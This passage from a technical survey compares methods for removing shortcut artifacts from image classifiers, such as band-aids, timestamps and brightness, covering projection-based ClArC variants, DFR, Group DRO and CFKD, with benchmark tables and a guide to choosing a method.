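Conditional correction worked better in a more recent experiment. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images to text and can misclassify an object when someone writes a misleading word on it. The correction mutes the attention heads that respond to written words, rather than projecting along a CAV. In one version of CLIP, muting them only when a condition was met was as effective on all the attack benchmarks as muting them for every image, with no measured loss of clean accuracy. In a larger version, conditional muting kept most of the benefit.

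## Choosing between projection and retraining

Bareeva and colleagues inserted the projection without changing the model head, and in several networks the head then apparently assigned nearly every image to the same class. Training can adapt a head to work without the artifact, but it takes longer than projection, and some training methods also need more labels.

### How the retraining methods work

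Augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC) uses the same formula as P-ClArC, but its reference is the mean activation of images with the artifact. Each altered activation gets the value along *v* that is typical of images with a band-aid. The original head would classify almost all of these lesions as moles, so A-ClArC fine-tunes it on the altered activations until it separates the lesions by other features. Anders and colleagues alter randomly chosen activations during training, so the head also trains on unaltered ones. A-ClArC needs the same artifact labels as P-ClArC, plus training images with class labels.

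RR-ClArC, already familiar from the comparison of CAVs, leaves the activations alone and penalises the head's sensitivity along *v* during training. If **f**(*a*) is the list of class scores and **m** contains one weight per class, the objective is

L = L_class + λ (∇[**m** · **f**(a)] · v)²

where L_class is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets is the directional derivative of the weighted scores along *v*. To correct a single class, one sets its weight to 1 and the others to 0.

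To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues choose each weight at random as +1 or −1 for every image. With equal weights, opposite sensitivities can cancel. If the derivative is 1.4 for "mole" and −0.5 for another class, the penalty is 0.9² = 0.81, and with 1.4 and −1.4 it would be zero. With random signs, the average penalty in the first case is the sum of the squares, 1.96 + 0.25 = 2.21. This sum can be zero only if no class is sensitive to *v*. RR-ClArC needs the same labels and training images as A-ClArC, and a search for a good λ.

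Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, without using an artifact direction. It assumes that the network has learned useful features but that its last layer gives the artifact too much weight. The images are grouped by class and artifact label, and the last layer is retrained on the same number from each group. The smallest group limits this number, so 12 melanomas with band-aids would allow only 12 images per group. Images that the network has not trained on work best.

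Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) uses the same groups but trains the whole network on all the images, giving more weight to groups with a high loss. Because a large network can memorise a small group, the method relies on strong regularisation and early stopping. It needs a group label for every training and validation image.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing images. A generative model changes each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher, normally a human expert, judges the result. If adding a band-aid changes the prediction from melanoma to mole, the teacher still labels the image a melanoma, and the method adds it to the training set with that label. If the lesion itself has changed into a mole, the method discards the image.

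CFKD needs no artifact labels, and it works even if every band-aid in the data is next to a mole. But it requires a good generative model and a teacher's time. It is also hard to scale beyond two classes, because each counterfactual covers only one change of class, and with eight classes each image has seven possible changes.

### An early comparison of projection and fine-tuning

Dreyer and colleagues introduced RR-ClArC in 2023 and compared it with P-ClArC and A-ClArC on four datasets. They added artifacts to three of these themselves: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a message hidden in the pixel values of melanoma images, and a timestamp on ImageNet pictures of tench, a kind of fish. They also put the timestamp on 0.1% of all ImageNet training images and relabelled these as tench, which makes that artifact partly a backdoor. The artifact in the fourth dataset, CelebA, occurs naturally,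 as people with collars there are rarely blond.

They used pattern CAVs at the last convolutional layer and fine-tuned every network for ten epochs. For P-ClArC, this was ordinary fine-tuning before the projection was applied, so the head never adapted to the projection. Each cell gives accuracy in percent on clean test images, then on images with the artifact.

| Network | Artifact | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
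|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| VGG16 | Hidden message | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| VGG16 | Collar | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
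| ResNet18 | Hidden message | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ResNet18 | Timestamp | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ResNet18 | Collar | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Hidden message | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
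| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Collar | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on artifact images in all twelve cases, tying with P-ClArC in one, and lost at most 5.5 points on clean images. A-ClArC also raised accuracy on artifact images in every case. P-ClArC raised it in eight cases and beat A-ClArC in four.

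P-ClArC's side effects were either very small or severe. It changed clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points in eight cases. In the other four, clean accuracy fell by 13 to 64.5 points, and in three of those, accuracy on artifact images fell too. Measuring clean accuracy is therefore a quick way to spot most failures, but not the one for collars in EfficientNet-B0.

The comparison gave RR-ClArC an advantage because the researchers tried 22 values of its λ and chose the best on validation images, but kept P-ClArC at one layer. The best λ also varied widely. For the brightened X-rays, it was 10⁸ in VGG16 and 5 × 10¹¹ in EfficientNet-B0.

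RR-ClArC can also correct one class without affecting others. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp, such as "digital clock". In VGG16, P-ClArC and A-ClArC clearly lowered accuracy on these classes, while RR-ClArC preserved it when the penalty applied only to "tench". In ResNet18, P-ClArC raised accuracy on these classes. The researchers explain that the projection also raises below-average values along *v*, which can strengthen the evidence for a clock.

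### Fine-tuning the head after projection

P-ClArC needs no training if the artifact occurs in only one class and the head already classifies clean images well. The projection gives every image the clean value along *v*, and the head's decision boundary is roughly right at that value. Delzer and Bender point out that this can fail when the artifact occurs in several classes at different rates.

For example, suppose 98% of class B has the artifact and 98% of class A does not. Let *x* be the valid evidence, 1 for B and −1 for A, and let *q* be 1 with the artifact and 0 without. A head trained on these data might compute the score

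s = x + 4q − 2

where a positive score means B. Setting *q* to 0 for every image gives B a score of −1 and A a score of −3, so the head assigns everything to A. The valid evidence still separates the classes, and changing the bias from −2 to 0 would classify every image correctly. Fine-tuning can make this adjustment, and it can also teach the head to use valid features that it had neglected.

Some of the single-class collapses in Bareeva and colleagues' experiments may have had a similar cause. If so, fine-tuning for a few epochs, or even just adjusting the thresholds, might have restored much of the lost accuracy.

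Fine-tuning on the original training images may make the head rely more on whatever the projection leaves of the artifact's shift, because that remainder still predicts the class in the training data. One way to limit this is to monitor accuracy separately for each combination of class and artifact label and stop training when the lowest of these accuracies begins to fall.

The layers before the projection must stay frozen because *v* describes how those layers encode the artifact. If training changes them, they can encode it in a different direction that the projection does not remove. Training encourages this change because the artifact still helps to predict the class in the training data. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC require the same layers to stay frozen for the same reason. Any batch normalisation layers among the frozen layers must also be in evaluation mode, because otherwise they update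 their running averages during training even when their weights are frozen.

With R-ClArC, one could use a fine-tuned copy of the head for projected images and keep the original head for images that do not meet the condition, so that predictions for the latter would not change.

### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, DFR, Group DRO and CFKD under difficult conditions. They did not test R-ClArC, which would have suited few of their datasets because unwanted features such as gender or background brightness are present in every image.

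They used five datasets, each with two classes. Two of them, Squares and CelebA with blond hair (Blond), also featured in their layer tests. The others were:

- Smiling, made of CelebA faces with a watermark whose opacity correlates with smiling.
- Camelyon17, microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, where the colour depends on the hospital.
- Follicles, microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, where size correlates with the stage but does not define it.

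Every dataset except Follicles has two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the unwanted feature has one value in 98% of one class and the other value in 98% of the other class. The two smallest groups each have 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, the feature is evenly split in one class and split 98 to 2 in the other, leaving only one group that small. Follicles has 1,507 images in its natural proportions, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

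The researchers trained a ResNet18 from scratch on each version and then corrected it. For P-ClArC, they used average group accuracy on the validation images to choose the layer, the class that supplies the examples, the type of CAV and the pooling method. As in the layer tests, the scores reflect the combined effect of projection and fine-tuning.

The table gives average group accuracy, then worst group accuracy, in percent. The test sets are large, except for Follicles. All methods except CFKD used the true labels for the unwanted feature.

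| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
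| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
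| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Averaged over the nine rows, P-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 64.7% to 75.2%. RR-ClArC reached 78.9% and CFKD 84.1%. P-ClArC's mean worst group accuracy was 47.9%, about the same as Group DRO's 48.4% and well below RR-ClArC's 60.5%. For asymmetric Smiling, the network corrected with P-ClArC still misclassified about six in seven images in its worst group.

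Delzer and Bender attribute much of this to having so few images. Eight examples may give a poor CAV, and two validation images cannot reliably identify the best setting. For Follicles, they selected a filter CAV at layer 8, which scored 76.6% on the test images. A pattern CAV with otherwise identical settings would have scored 81.1%, ahead of RR-ClArC.

However, a shortage of examples for the CAV cannot be the whole explanation. In the asymmetric versions, the evenly split class has 200 training images with each value of the unwanted feature, enough for a decent estimate. Yet P-ClArC did not remove a larger share of the errors in these versions than in the symmetric ones. It removed about 55% in both versions of Squares. For Smiling, it removed 30% in the symmetric version and only 15% in the asymmetric one.

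The conditions were unfavourable for DFR and Group DRO. DFR usually had only 32 images for retraining, all from the original training set. Most networks already classified these images perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that had already fitted the training data.

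CFKD's lead needs independent confirmation because Bender helped devise the method. Its teacher was also a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 generated images for each version with 1,000 original images. CFKD did not help on asymmetric Camelyon17, and the researchers could not determine why because judging altered tissue images requires expert knowledge.

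### Imperfect labels and training time

The researchers repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine versions, but for neither version of Blond. The table gives average group accuracy with these labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 64.2 | 76.1 | 86.8 |
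| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 68.8 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.1 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 68.8 |

P-ClArC still improved on the uncorrected network in all five cases, while RR-ClArC made it worse for Follicles. Switching from true to SpRAy labels changed RR-ClArC's score by between +7.2 and −11.7 points, and P-ClArC's by between +1.7 and −9.0. Part of this is probably chance, since P-ClArC's 9-point drop was on asymmetric Squares, where the SpRAy labels were almost perfect. P-ClArC with SpRAy labels also did some harm that the averages don't show, lowering worst group accuracy for Camelyon17 from 42.1% to 32.2%.

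For RR-ClArC, choosing the wrong setting seems to have done more damage than a bad CAV. With SpRAy labels for Smiling, the setting ranked twelfth on the validation images would have done about as well on the test images as the best one found with true labels, but a worse setting ranked first because validation images were mislabelled.

Projection was also much faster. Fine-tuning after projection took at most 25 epochs, typically one or two minutes. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 epochs, each 10% to 100% slower than in ordinary training. Its results were also very sensitive to the settings. Group DRO often took several hundred epochs, though never more than two hours on these small datasets. DFR converged fastest, and CFKD required the most computation.

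### Medical images and vision transformers

In their 2025 medical study, Pahde and colleagues tested P-ClArC, R-ClArC and RR-ClArC with artifacts they inserted into one class of each dataset. R-ClArC corrected an input only when a CAV detected the artifact. They measured accuracy on clean images and on test images from all classes with the artifact inserted. The table gives the ResNet50 results in percent.

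| Dataset | Artifact | RR-ClArC, clean | P-ClArC, clean | R-ClArC, clean | R-ClArC, with artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | Black microscope circle | 86 | 82 | 87 | 60 |
| HyperKvasir | Timestamp | 97 | 83 | 97 | 92 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Extra brightness | 82 | 72 | 81 | 76 |

R-ClArC avoided the clean-image losses of P-ClArC and matched RR-ClArC to within a point, without retraining. It left a five-point gap between clean and artifact images for the timestamp and the brightness, but a 27-point gap for the microscope circle. The circle covers the edges of the picture and may hide useful skin, so some of that gap may not come from the shortcut.

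Pahde and colleagues also report successful corrections in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and represents each one by a vector called a token. Each layer mixes information across tokens, so tokens far from a band-aid may also encode it. Projecting only the tokens at the band-aid's position could miss much of its effect.

*Inference Dynamics* measures this spread in both convolutional networks and transformers. It runs an image through the network with and without a visual cue. At one layer, it then replaces the activations at the cue's position with those from the version without the cue. If *s* is the original score, *s*₀ the score without the cue and *s*ₗ the score after the replacement at layer *l*, the share of the cue's effect that disappears is

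Wₗ = (s − sₗ) / (s − s₀)

Because this share falls sharply in later layers, the paper concludes that correcting a fixed late layer may change the final prediction without removing the accumulated dependence on the cue.

That is a reason to also test earlier layers, but it does not show that late projection or DFR must fail. The replacement affects only the cue's original position, whereas P-ClArC can project every position and DFR reweights features from the whole image. However, Delzer and Bender suspect that DFR struggled with simple features such as background brightness because earlier layers separate them better.

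### Which method to try first

The table below combines results from different networks and datasets, so it is a guide to which method to try first, not a prediction of which will work best. In the table, a "sample" means artifact and clean images from at least one class. Testing any of the methods requires artifact images from every class, which can often be made by pasting the artifact into clean images.

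| Labels available | Training one can afford | Where the artifact occurs | Classes | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sample | None | In a minority of images | Any number | R-ClArC with an artifact detector |
| A sample | None | In most images | Few, none of which needs the feature | P-ClArC |
| A sample, plus validation images from every group | Minutes | In several classes, at different rates | Few | P-ClArC with a fine-tuned head |
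| A sample | Minutes, with no search for λ | Mainly in one class | Few, none of which needs the feature | A-ClArC |
| A sample, plus validation images from every group | Hours, including a search for λ | Mainly in one class | Many, some of which need the feature | RR-ClArC, penalising only the affected class |
| Group labels for a balanced set, with roughly 100 or more images per group | Minutes | Present and absent in every class | Few | DFR, preferably on images not used in training |
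| Group labels for all training and validation images | Full training | Present and absent in every class | Few | Group DRO |
| No artifact labels, but an expert who can judge generated images | Enough to train a generative model | Anywhere, even in all images of one class and none of the other | Two | CFKD |
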